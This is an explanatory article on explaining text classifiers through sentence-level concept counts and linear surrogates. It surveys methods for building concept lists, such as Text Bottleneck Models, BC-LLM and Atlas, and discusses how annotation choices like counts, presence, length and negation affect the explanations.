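# Explaining text classifiers by counting concepts in their inputs

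## What an explanation by concept counts is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort customer complaints by product or label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples and store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical parameters. Nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from those parameters. One alternative is to describe how the classifier's outputs vary with its inputs. Explanation by concept counts does this with a list of concepts, which are things a text might contain, such as a complaint about the service. Someone counts how often each concept occurs in the inputs and works out how the counts relate to the classifier's output.

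Explanations more commonly list influential words. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on them and fits a score to each word. Other methods draw a heat-map over the text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of such methods, note that an explanation tied to specific words has little room for abstraction. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, describe a news article that a classifier files under sports. The heat-map, which sometimes highlights punctuation too, marks "player", "coach", "basketball" and "nba", and the reader has to sort these words into roles, games and leagues and then judge whether they mattered.

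A word list can also miss the pattern that drives the prediction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give an example in which nearly all the training reviews that mention food (burgers, salsa) are positive. The classifier then labels a complaint about a Thai steak as positive, although "Thai steak" never occurred in training, because it has learned to associate food in general with praise. A heat-map that highlights "steak" would not show that association.

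They also tested whether such links depend on just a handful of words. For each concept, they masked the ten words most strongly associated with it and retrained DistilBERT, a small language model. Averaged over eight concepts, the tilt that a concept gave to the predictions fell from 4.90 to 4.41 percentage points, though it grew for two of the eight. Masking more words would presumably have reduced it further.

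Madsen and colleagues warn that more abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect what the model does less closely.

### List, count, relate

A concept here is a property of text that a person can name and recognise. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding* (2023) defines it as a high-level feature of the text, such as "food quality" in a restaurant review, while *SelfExplain* (2021) also includes single words, phrases and whole paragraphs. The narrower definition suits counting better, because counting single words just produces a word list again.

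The method has three steps, illustrated here with an invented sentence from a restaurant review: "The pasta was superb, but our waiter ignored us for forty minutes."

1. **List.** Someone fixes the concepts that the explanation may mention. Suppose there are three: praises the food, complains about the service, mentions the price.
2. **Count.** An annotator, which may be a person, a dictionary, a software tool or a language model, goes through the review and marks which concepts occur in each sentence. The sentence above gets yes, yes and no. If the review has three more sentences, two of them also about the waiter and none about food or price, its counts are 1, 3 and 0.
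3. **Relate.** The annotator does the same for a few thousand reviews, the classifier labels or scores each one, and an analyst fits a simple model that reproduces the classifier's outputs from the counts. This simple model is the surrogate.

A linear surrogate has the form

g(x) = b + w_1 n_1(x) + w_2 n_2(x) + … + w_K n_K(x)

where n_k(x) is the number of sentences in text x that contain concept k, w_k is the fitted weight of that concept, and b is a baseline. Say the baseline is 0.2, praise for the food has a weight of 0.8 and a complaint about the service has a weight of −0.6. The review then scores 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is below zero and so negative. The explanation reads: three complaints about the service outweighed one compliment to the kitchen.

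The outputs in the third step have to be the classifier's own predictions. A surrogate fitted to the correct labels would describe restaurant reviews rather than the classifier, and it would go wrong where the classifier makes mistakes, which is often where people most want an explanation. Shi and colleagues explicitly choose to use the predictions, as do Moradi and Samwald (2020) in *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction*. Moradi and Samwald group medical texts by the class the classifier gave them, then look for concepts typical of each group.

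The explanation can include only concepts on the list. If the classifier also responds to something unlisted, such as the length of a review, the explanation either omits that influence or attributes it to a listed concept that tends to occur alongside the unlisted one.

### Two senses of counting

How often a concept occurs can be measured within one text or across a collection. The concept count in the equation above is the number of sentences in one text that contain the concept. The concept's prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that contain it at least once.

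Suppose that in a collection of ten reviews, one customer complains about the service in five sentences and the other nine do not mention it. In another collection of ten, five customers complain in one sentence each. Both collections contain five complaining sentences, but the prevalence is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. Prevalence alone cannot show whether a classifier treats five complaints in a review as worse than one, because a review counts the same however many complaints it contains.

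Much of the published work counts only the number of texts in which a concept appears. The BioCIE method, whose fuller account is Moradi and Samwald's *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020), uses a tool called MetaMap to match phrases against a large medical thesaurus. A sentence about chemotherapy for brain metastases becomes a set of six concepts, including "Chemotherapy" and the less helpful "Role" and "Evaluation". Because this is a set, a drug that a text names five times appears in it only once. BioCIE then counts across texts, comparing how common a concept is among the texts of one predicted class with how common it is overall.

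They call the result the concept's confidence and define it as the first proportion divided by the second. A concept four times as common in the class as in the whole collection would therefore score 4, but none of the values they print exceeds 1. Those values look more like the share of texts containing the concept that the classifier put in the class.

*UNMASK* (2026) also reports how often features occur across texts. It lists ten features of MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier must predict whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Three of the features are versions of "the two sentences share many words", and they hold for between 26% and 89% of the training examples. A high percentage shows that a classifier had plenty of opportunity to learn from a feature, but not that it did. *UNMASK* then removes the features to test whether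 the classifier learned from them.

### One prediction or the whole classifier

An explanation can also be local, accounting for one prediction, or global, describing the classifier's behaviour in general. A linear surrogate gives both from the same equation. In the invented review, the local explanation is that the complaints about the service took off 1.8 points, while the global explanation is that each sentence of complaint takes 0.6 points off any review. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate kind, the class explanation, which covers everything the classifier puts in one category.

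Explanations get longer as their scope widens. Moradi and Samwald measured this on BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. To reproduce 80% of its predictions, they needed on average 4 units for a single prediction, 22 for a class and 110 for the whole classifier. A unit is one concept or a small group of concepts that occur together. Few people can keep 110 units in mind, but the explanations of single predictions are easy to understand. In one example, BioBERT's task was to classify a sentence on combination chemotherapy in small-cell lung cancer by the relation between disease and treatment. The explanation consists of the treatment (confidence 1.0), the disease (0.96) and the two together (1.0).

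### Existing classifiers and classifiers built on concepts

The explanations described so far are called post-hoc because they explain a classifier that already exists. Their practical advantage is that they don't change the classifier, so it stays as accurate as it was. The usual objection, which Madsen and colleagues take seriously, is that they may be false, because a surrogate can match the classifier's outputs even if the classifier arrives at them very differently.

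The alternative is to build a classifier that predicts through concepts from the start. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the standard design, the concept bottleneck model. One layer has a single unit for each concept, and the final prediction depends only on that layer. *EDUCE* (2019) applies a similar idea to text. For each concept, the model picks out one excerpt and uses it to determine whether the concept is present. Text Bottleneck Models, described in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding*, also predict through concepts.

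Such models need no surrogate, because the concept values are the actual input to the last step. But the step from words to concept values can be as opaque as any other neural network. If a unit labelled "service" actually responds to the word "waiter", the explanation is wrong and its reader cannot tell.

"Concept explanation" also commonly means finding concepts in a network's internal activations, which is the subject of most of the survey by Lee and colleagues. One technique is to feed the network examples with and without a concept and look for the direction in its activations that separates them. This requires access to the network's internals, whereas concept counting needs only texts and outputs, so it also works on a classifier that a company offers solely through an online interface.

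### Older ways of counting concepts

The counting step is much older than neural classifiers. In the 1960s, Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard developed the General Inquirer, a program that looked up the words of a text in a dictionary of categories and counted the matches. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which James Pennebaker and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, works the same way and reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category, such as negative emotion. Social scientists used these programs to study texts and the people who wrote them. Both programs counted individual words, so one repetitive sentence could give a category a high score.

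Computer scientists came to concept counts from the bag of words, the simplest way to turn a document into numbers, which tallies the document's words and ignores their order. A bag of concepts replaces the words with broader units. *N-gram-Based Low-Dimensional Representation for Document Classification* (2014) represents each short phrase by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It then groups the phrases into K clusters and describes a document by K entries, each of which depends on the presence of phrases from one cluster. Kim, Kim and Cho (2017) likewise clustered word vectors and counted how often the words of each cluster occurred in a document. Sentiment researchers have used grammar instead. For example, *A Context-based Disambiguation Model for Sentiment Concepts Using a Bag-of-concepts Approach* (2020) shows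 a customer's sentence about contacting a phone service reduced to "contact_to_phone_service", "phone_service" and "discharge_device".

These representations were designed as inputs to a classifier. Using them to explain the classifier also requires naming them, because a cluster of phrases, like a neuron, has no name and is not a concept until someone examines it and finds a name for it.

### The nearest existing methods

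The full scheme, which fits a surrogate to sentence-level concept counts, has no standard name, and each of the closest published methods differs from it in some way.

Zhou and colleagues use the most similar counting method. They worked with reviews of shoes, films, restaurants and other businesses, and with a set of yes-or-no questions. One of these datasets already had human labels. For the others, they asked ChatGPT which concepts occurred in each sentence and counted the occurrences. From the most frequent concepts, they chose two or three per dataset that should not affect the answer, such as acting, comedy and music for films. ChatGPT then labelled each text twice for the chosen concepts, and they kept only the labels on which both runs agreed.

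A concept's effect on a classifier's predictions can be measured by comparing accuracies. Let Δ_1 be the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews that contain the concept minus its accuracy on positive reviews that do not, and let Δ_0 be the same difference for negative reviews. The bias is Δ_1 − Δ_0. If mentioning music makes a film review more likely to be classified as positive, accuracy rises on positive reviews and falls on negative ones, so the bias is above zero. For DistilBERT trained on ordinary film reviews, the bias was 12.07 percentage points. It barely showed in overall accuracy, which differed by less than three points between reviews with and without music, because the gain on positive reviews and the loss on negative ones largely cancelled.

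The bias also changed with the training data. On Yelp reviews, "service" had a bias of 2.44. Retraining the classifier on data in which every review mentioning service was negative lowered that bias to −3.85.

The counts are used only to choose the concepts. The bias depends only on whether a text contains a concept, and there is no surrogate model. The paper's annotation prompt gives ChatGPT five whole reviews at a time, so "sentence" may well mean "review", in which case the "sentence" counts are numbers of texts.

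*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) works sentence by sentence and fits a surrogate to the predictions of large language models, but it doesn't count concepts. Its method, ProtoSurE, splits a text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, then scores each sentence for its similarity to a set of prototypes, which start out as the centres of clusters of training sentences. In the paper's example of a hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. A sentence about helpful front-desk staff adds 0.70 and one about breakfast adds 0.45, for a total of 2.02. If every similarity were replaced with 1 or 0, the sum would be a linear surrogate on concept counts, like the one in the equation above.

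The limitations that Wei and colleagues list would remain after the replacement. ProtoSurE ignores the order of the sentences and assumes that each one makes sense by itself, which is not always true of reviews. For example, "We asked for the bill. Forty minutes later we were still asking." is one complaint about the service spread over two sentences, and different annotators could count it as 0, 1 or 2.

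## How the list of concepts is drawn up

Lists of concepts come from experts, from the texts themselves or from a language model, and several recent methods combine the last two. Researchers built most of these methods to train new classifiers or to summarise collections of texts. The lists therefore contain concepts that help to predict the correct label, or that someone expects to help, but a particular classifier may respond to something else.

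### Expert lists

For *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) collected adjectives that the research literature uses to describe hate speech and counter speech (replies that answer hate with facts or empathy), then extended and refined the list with social scientists. A language model scores how well each adjective fits a post, and a small classifier predicts the label from the scores. The scores are graded and apply to the whole post, so the method doesn't count concepts.

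Adjectives capture a post's tone and intention, and a reader can easily check them against the post. They are less useful for describing its topic. For example, if a classifier flagged every post that mentions a religious group, a list of adjectives would have no entry for such mentions.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues note that a language model could also supply the adjectives. The model's list might differ a lot from the experts' and still predict the labels about as well, so good accuracy would be weak evidence that a list contains the concepts a given classifier uses.

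Existing vocabularies save the experts some work. The medical thesaurus that MetaMap uses, for example, covers diseases and treatments in detail, but it is a poor source of concepts about style.

### Phrases from the training texts

*SelfExplain* uses a parser to break each training sentence into its grammatical phrases, and treats every phrase as a concept. It explains each prediction with two lists. The first ranks the phrases in the input sentence by a relevance score, which estimates how much each phrase contributes to the prediction. The second contains the phrases from the training data that are closest to the sentence in the model's internal representation.

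The method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which concepts might matter, and people seem to like its explanations. Fourteen graduate students compared explanations of film-review excerpts, and the method scored 29% higher for understandability than the better of two older methods.

Some of the phrases are odd. One reviewer joked that the film, like the Iditarod sled-dog race, seemed to last for days. The top phrase from the review was "for days", and the phrases from the training data were "exploitation piece" and "heart attack". None of them conveys that the film was too long. For a review that complained of "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the top phrases were "comprehensible" and "the lack of". Small edits can also change the ranking. In one pair of nearly identical sentences about a charming journey, adding "of people" at the end made it a top phrase.

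A list of phrases leaves out concepts that no single phrase expresses, such as irony or the absence of something a reader would expect. It also lists "great food" and "excellent taste" as two separate concepts, so a count of either would miss part of the praise.

### Concept libraries built from tags

Grouping expressions with similar meanings deals with the second problem. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this on a very large scale to build Atlas, a concept library. They used Atlas to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts. An analyst could apply the same procedure to a collection of reviews.

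1. **Tag.** They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage on the odds of finding a rare Pokémon got "video-games", "how-to" and "technical", among others. The result was about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. **Cluster.** They converted each distinct tag into a vector and sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters, with the aim that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed.
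3. **Name.** For each remaining cluster, a language model read 50 to 100 of the tags and wrote a short label and a one-sentence description.
4. **Merge.** They linked concepts whose labels and descriptions had very similar vectors and had a language model write a single label for each linked group. After two or three rounds, about 33,600 concepts remained. Short fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content brought the total to 33,732.

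The first step deliberately produces too many tags, because later steps can merge synonyms but cannot recover a concept that the first step missed. The library also reflects the documents used to build it, with 38% of its concepts falling under science.

A separate model then marks which concepts occur in each chunk of new text. Adding up the marks in each passage of a long document would give that passage's concept counts, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues use the marks as training data instead of counting them.

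A language model can write a fluent name for a cluster that makes no sense, so they checked the names with people. For each concept they listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks, measured by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is the frequency of word w in chunks with concept c divided by its frequency in all chunks. Nine people saw these word lists for 100 concepts, wrote a name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. It did in 55% of the responses, 27% were borderline and 17% judged the words incoherent or noisy.

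Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the names that people had written averaged 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts got 2.72 or less. This is a good result for Atlas, because the people who wrote names worked from the same words that the raters saw, whereas the language model worked from the tags. The ratings support the names but don't show whether a given classifier responds to any of the concepts.

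### Asking a language model for concepts

Asking a language model which concepts matter for a task is much quicker. Researchers routinely do this for image classifiers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) prompts a language model for the most important features for recognising a goldfish, or for the things most commonly seen around a tench. A filter then removes long answers and near-synonyms. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes filters that also remove concepts that are too similar to the class itself or do not occur in the training data.

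When the list of concepts is drawn up from the class names, the concepts for a class such as "goldfish" reflect what people generally write about goldfish. The list will probably lack anything peculiar to the dataset, which is often what a classifier has wrongly learned.

### Text Bottleneck Models

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) prompt the language model GPT-4 with examples that the current list cannot explain, and it proposes concepts. Their Text Bottleneck Model is itself a classifier. GPT-4 scores texts on the concepts, and a linear layer predicts the label from the scores.

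The list starts empty and grows one concept at a time. Suppose it contains atmosphere and food quality. One reviewer praises both but complains that the menu is limited, and gives three stars. Another praises everything and gives five. The two reviews have identical scores on these two concepts, so the linear layer must predict the same rating for both. To find such cases, the method groups each training text with the ten texts whose scores are most similar and picks the 20 groups with the largest errors. GPT-4 receives these examples with their correct labels, a description of the dataset and the current list. It then proposes a concept that would separate the examples, in this case menu variety.

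A second prompt repairs vague questions and formatting errors. The method then refits the linear layer with the new concept and keeps the concept only if predictions on a random subset of 100 training texts improve by more than a set threshold. The cycle runs 30 times, so the list has at most 30 concepts. Ludan and colleagues contrast this with *SelfExplain*, whose list contains hundreds of thousands of phrases.

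Each concept comes with a question, a set of possible answers, a guide to choosing among them and a number for each answer. For a product's build quality, a positive answer scores +1, a negative answer scores −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" score 0. GPT-4 first copies the relevant snippets of the text, then reasons about them and answers the question. In one restaurant review, the snippet "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed" supports the answer "wide variety".

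These scores rate each concept once per text instead of counting how often it appears. A review with one snippet praising the menu scores +1, and so does a review with five. A review that calls a product sturdy but its materials poor scores 0 for build quality, the same as a review that never mentions build quality. Separate counts of praise and complaint would distinguish the two, with 1 and 1 for the first review and 0 and 0 for the second. The snippets could supply these counts, but the linear layer doesn't receive them.

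The linear layer has the same form as the surrogate described earlier, with the score s_k(x) in place of the count n_k(x). In one example, a restaurant review scores +1 each for customer recommendation and menu variety and −1 each for atmosphere and value for money, and the weighted sum comes to three stars.

Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. The table gives averages. The rating tasks cover restaurant reviews, business reviews and hate speech, and the others include news topics, patents and fake news.

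| Model | Sentiment, 3 datasets (accuracy) | Ratings, 3 datasets (mean squared error, lower is better) | Other tasks, 6 datasets (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 0.671 | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.593 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4, up to 10 examples in the prompt | 84.0% | 0.783 | 76.5% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 0.866 | 71.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 1.123 | 67.1% |
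| Naive Bayes on word frequencies | 64.3% | 1.781 | 49.4% |

Using concepts lowers accuracy only slightly on sentiment but much more on other tasks. On fake news, the method reached 75.5%, against 95.0% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that some tasks don't break down into independent concepts. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum cannot express that. The comparison with BERT and DeBERTa somewhat favors the method, because 250 texts are few for fine-tuning, whereas GPT-4 can draw on its earlier training when scoring.

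Three of the authors also checked the concepts from six datasets by hand. On average, 25% repeated an earlier concept and 15% amounted to the label itself. Another 9% were harder to judge than the label, 6% were subjective, and only 1% were irrelevant to the task as a person understands it.

Working from errors can turn up concepts that a person would be unlikely to think of. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as MNLI, which is meant to require reading both sentences. But the method's concepts for SNLI included "Hypothesis Truthfulness" and "Premise Verification", each of which concerns only one sentence. Earlier research had found that the wording of one sentence is often enough to predict the answer in such datasets.

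### Replacing concepts as well as adding them

A Text Bottleneck Model shows GPT-4 only a few errors at a time and never removes a concept once it has accepted it. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) criticise both practices in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. They also object to fixing a large pool of candidates in advance, because concepts have endless variants. For example, variants of "smoking status" include "has quit smoking" and "substance use". If the pool lacks the right variant, the model may mislead its users about what matters.

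Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list, often of about five concepts, and goes on replacing its members. A language model first extracts key phrases from every text, such as "diabetes" from a doctor's note, and uses the most predictive ones to suggest an initial list. The method then repeats four steps:

1. It drops one concept from the list.
2. It finds the key phrases that best predict the label in a random part of the data (half, for example), given the remaining concepts. The language model sees these phrases and proposes replacements. "Chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" might lead to "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
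3. The language model answers the new questions for every text.
4. The rest of the data decides whether a replacement goes through.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min(1, p(y_B | y_A, new list) / p(y_B | y_A, old list))

where y_A stands for the labels in the part used for the proposal and y_B for the labels in the rest. If the new list makes the labels in B twice as probable, the replacement always goes through. If it makes them half as probable, the replacement goes through half the time. In practice the language model proposes several candidates at once, which saves queries and makes the formula longer.

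Giving the language model only part of the data is a compromise. With no data, it would propose many useless concepts, and if it were given all the data, none would be left to check its proposals. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the search settles on the lists that best predict the label, even if the language model's proposals are poor.

The search produces many lists, and the share that contain a concept indicates how well the data support it. In a study of heart-failure patients returning to hospital, 76% of the lists included the concept "history of drug use".

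To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, researchers simulated an outcome that depended on five facts in hospital notes: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the true concepts. It also kept several versions of the smoking concept, which could not be distinguished using the data.

One test compared sources for the list on the task of distinguishing bird species within a family from images. Accuracy was 55.5% when choosing from 370 concepts that a language model had suggested without key phrases from the images, 65.8% when choosing from 312 features that people had defined and annotated, and 68.0% with BC-LLM. The difference between the last two is too small to show which is better, but access to the data clearly helped the language model.

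In the heart-failure study, four clinicians rated the concepts for relevance from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. These ratings are reassuring for a model that doctors will use, but they would be weaker evidence for an explanation of someone else's classifier, which may have learned to use features that clinicians would consider irrelevant.

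### Optimising statements in plain English

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses natural-language predicates, statements that are true or false of a text, such as "discusses the U.S. Election". Each predicate contributes 1 if it is true and 0 if not, so it records whether a subject is present but not how often it comes up.

Predicates are written in English, so they can't be adjusted in small steps the way a model's numbers are in ordinary training. The method therefore starts by representing each predicate as a vector v. A neural network computes a vector e_x for every text x, and the product v · e_x approximates the predicate's value of 1 or 0 for that text. Standard optimisation finds the v that fits the data best. To turn v back into English, the method sorts a sample of texts by v · e_x and asks a language model what the texts with high values have in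 common. It keeps the candidate predicates whose values correlate best with v · e_x. It then repeatedly takes the least useful predicate on the list and looks for a better one in the same way.

Tests of the method used datasets built from known predicates. One had 20 classes of news article, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. An F1 score measured how well the recovered predicates matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. The method scored 0.73 on the news articles, while showing a language model some samples and asking it for predicates scored 0.51. On five clustering datasets, the averages were 0.64 and 0.27 respectively. The method sometimes produces redundant predicates, and it is slow because a language model has to check every candidate against every text.

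In one application, the labels recorded which of two language models users preferred. Llama-3-70B did better than Claude 3 Opus on open-ended questions and worse on technical questions and queries with code.

### Correct labels and the classifier's predictions

For ordinary classification tasks, all three search methods look for concepts that predict the correct label. An analyst who wants to explain an existing classifier can replace the correct labels with the classifier's predictions. A Text Bottleneck Model would then look for texts on which the linear layer and the classifier disagree, and BC-LLM would favour concepts that help reproduce the classifier's output.

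Suppose a classifier tends to label long reviews as negative, although long reviews are on average no worse than short ones. A search for concepts that predict the correct labels would gain nothing by keeping "is a long review". A search based on the classifier's predictions could keep it, but only if the language model proposed it, which it might not. Ludan and colleagues prompt the model for a concept "in the text" and give examples like explicit language, build quality and overly generous offers. Their method also shortens the texts when too few fit into the prompt, which could hide differences in length. Even when the search uses the classifier's predictions, the list contains only concepts that a person or model thinks of looking for.

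### Broad, narrow and overlapping concepts

A broad concept covers more texts and keeps the list short, but it can hide a distinction that the classifier makes. On an encyclopaedia dataset, Zhong and colleagues' method produced the predicate "a specific species of plant or animal" where the true list had separate entries for plants and animals. A classifier that treats plants and animals differently would look inconsistent if it were described using only the broader predicate.

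Narrow concepts have the opposite problem, since each occurs in few texts. When Ludan and colleagues cut the training set of restaurant reviews to 50, performance improved as concepts were added, up to about five, and then declined. One list included "Menu Misrepresentation", which did not appear in any of five runs with the full training set.

Near-duplicates make the weights hard to interpret. Suppose a list contains both "complains about the service" and "criticises the staff", and the two always have the same count. If the first concept would have a weight of −0.6 on its own, any two weights that add up to −0.6 fit equally well. The weights could be −0.3 and −0.3, or −1.0 and +0.4, and the second pair would suggest that criticising the staff makes a review more positive. Filters that compare the wording of concepts catch only some of these cases. For example, "mentions a birthday" and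 "mentions a cake" are different ideas, but they could occur in almost the same reviews.

Concepts that restate the label are more harmful, because they make the results look better. Ludan and colleagues did five runs on restaurant reviews, and the two with the smallest errors both included a concept of this kind, such as "Dining Experience" or "Overall Restaurant Quality". Saying that a review got five stars because the overall quality was high doesn't explain the rating. In a surrogate, such a concept would have a large weight and match the classifier closely, but only because the annotator had repeated the classification.

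### How many concepts people can use

The best evidence on list length comes from a study of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which concepts from a list appeared in a picture. With 8 concepts on the list, participants found 71.7% of those present. The figure fell to 61.0% with 16 concepts and 56.8% with 32, while the median time per picture rose from 17 to 46 seconds.

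The participants also saw how often explanations of different lengths gave the right prediction, and chose the length they preferred. Overall, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, although some of the methods they studied use more than a thousand.

The limit may be different for text. The participants had to find the concepts themselves, whereas in concept counting the annotator finds them and the reader only has to follow the sum. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation.

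The list can be longer than the explanation, because an analyst can start with hundreds of candidates and fit the surrogate with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A small number of concepts is often enough. In *AnyBottle* (2026), which takes its concepts from a model's activations, classifying news articles with about 94 concepts was as accurate as using 31,477 features (90.4%).

### The texts used for the explanation

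Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the explanation depends heavily on the data used to produce it. They fitted a surrogate to the predictions of a classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with each of two collections of images. The surrogate's inputs were which labelled objects each image contained. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. For a cornfield, one explanation included field and plant, and the other included tyre and dog.

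The classifier was the same each time, but the images and the objects labelled in them differed. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12.0% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other. The same could easily happen with text. A concept that almost never occurs in the chosen reviews cannot get a reliable weight, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using data similar to the classifier's training data, which is difficult when a company keeps that data secret.

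They also question the concepts themselves. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a simple model to recognise than a bathroom. They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strict, since several unreliable clues can together give a reliable answer. But a concept is suspect when it is harder to detect than the class it is meant to explain, as with the 9% of concepts in Text Bottleneck Models that were harder to judge than the label.

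## How concepts are detected and counted in each sentence

Once the list is fixed, the annotator records which concepts occur in each sentence of every text. Another invented review reads: "The tiramisu was superb. Our waiter forgot the wine and ignored us when we waved. Getting the bill took forty minutes." The concepts are the same three as before: praises the food, complains about the service, and mentions the price.

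### The table of sentences and concepts

A program splits the review into sentences, and the annotator judges each sentence on each concept. Three sentences and three concepts make nine judgements. Suppose each judgement is a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the concept is present, and 0.5 or more counts as a yes.

| | Praises the food | Complains about the service | Mentions the price |
|---|---|---|---|
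| The tiramisu was superb. | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Our waiter forgot the wine and ignored us when we waved. | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Getting the bill took forty minutes. | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Count (sentences with a yes) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Presence (any yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of sentences | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Maximum score | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The sentence about the bill is the doubtful case, because it is probably a complaint about the service and a bill is not quite a price.

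With 3,000 reviews of ten sentences each and 30 concepts, the table has 900,000 cells. A language model can judge all 30 concepts in one prompt, which takes much less computation than asking 30 times, but its answers may then influence each other.

Political scientists have compiled similar tables for decades. According to Benoit et al. (2025), the Manifesto Project has labelled the policy content of over three million sentences from 5,000 party manifestos. They add that nobody knows how reproducible these labels are, because repeating the work would cost too much.

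Its coders divide a sentence that makes two statements into two units. Daubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012) report that people do this very unreliably, whereas a program that splits at punctuation marks gives the same result every time. They argue that ordinary sentences are the better choice if both kinds of unit lead to the same measured content. *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) points out that existing language tools don't supply the boundaries between statements anyway.

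A splitting rule can be consistent and still make mistakes. For example, a rule that splits at every full stop will always cut "$4.50" in half. Punctuation also affects the counts. "The waiter was rude, the manager was worse and the bill took an hour" contains three complaints but has a count of 1 because it is one sentence. Written as three sentences, it would have a count of 3.

### When the four measures disagree

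The earlier surrogate had a baseline of 0.2 and weights of 0.8 for praising the food and −0.6 for complaining about the service. With these weights, the tiramisu review scores 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.2 using counts, which is negative, and 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4 using presence, which is positive. In practice an analyst would fit new weights for each measure, but with presence, one complaint would still have the same effect on the score as ten, whatever the weights.

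Now suppose the reviewer adds nine sentences about the drive to the restaurant. The counts, presence values and maximum scores stay the same, but the share of complaints drops from 67% to 17%. An explanation based on shares would give the complaints much less influence. That would be right for a classifier that averages over its whole input. If the classifier's output depends on the angriest sentence instead, that would be wrong, and the maximum score would be a better measure.

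*Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) criticises the use of shares to place parties on a left-right scale and proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' counts instead. For the review, this gives log(1/2) = −0.69, however much the reviewer writes about the drive. Analysts usually add a small constant to both counts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Going from one complaint to two changes the value as much as going from ten to twenty, which may be closer to how a classifier responds than a fixed penalty per complaint.

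### Longer texts collect higher counts

Suppose one sentence in ten complains about the service, in both short and long reviews. A review of five sentences then contains 0.5 complaints on average, and a review of fifty contains 5. If the classifier tends to label long reviews as negative for some other reason, complaints about the service will get a negative weight even if the classifier doesn't use them. Any other concept on the list, including praise for the food, could get a negative weight in the same way.

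The simplest fix is to add a term for the number of sentences to the surrogate, so that the concept weights reflect differences between reviews of the same length. Dividing the counts by length is less safe because it can make two unrelated counts correlated, since a small divisor makes both shares large.

Presence and maximum depend on length too, because each additional sentence gives the annotator another chance to make a mistake. If the annotator wrongly marks a concept in 5% of sentences, a 20-sentence review that never mentions the concept has a 64% chance of at least one false mark (1 − 0.95^20).

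Many BERT-based classifiers read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a long text. A complaint after that point cannot affect the prediction, so the annotator should use the same shortened text.

### Negation, irony and order

A dictionary that lists "bad" as a sign of complaint will wrongly flag "The service is not bad" as a complaint. Language models usually handle negation correctly, but they have more trouble with irony. In "Forty minutes for the bill. Lovely.", the second sentence looks like praise to an annotator who sees it alone.

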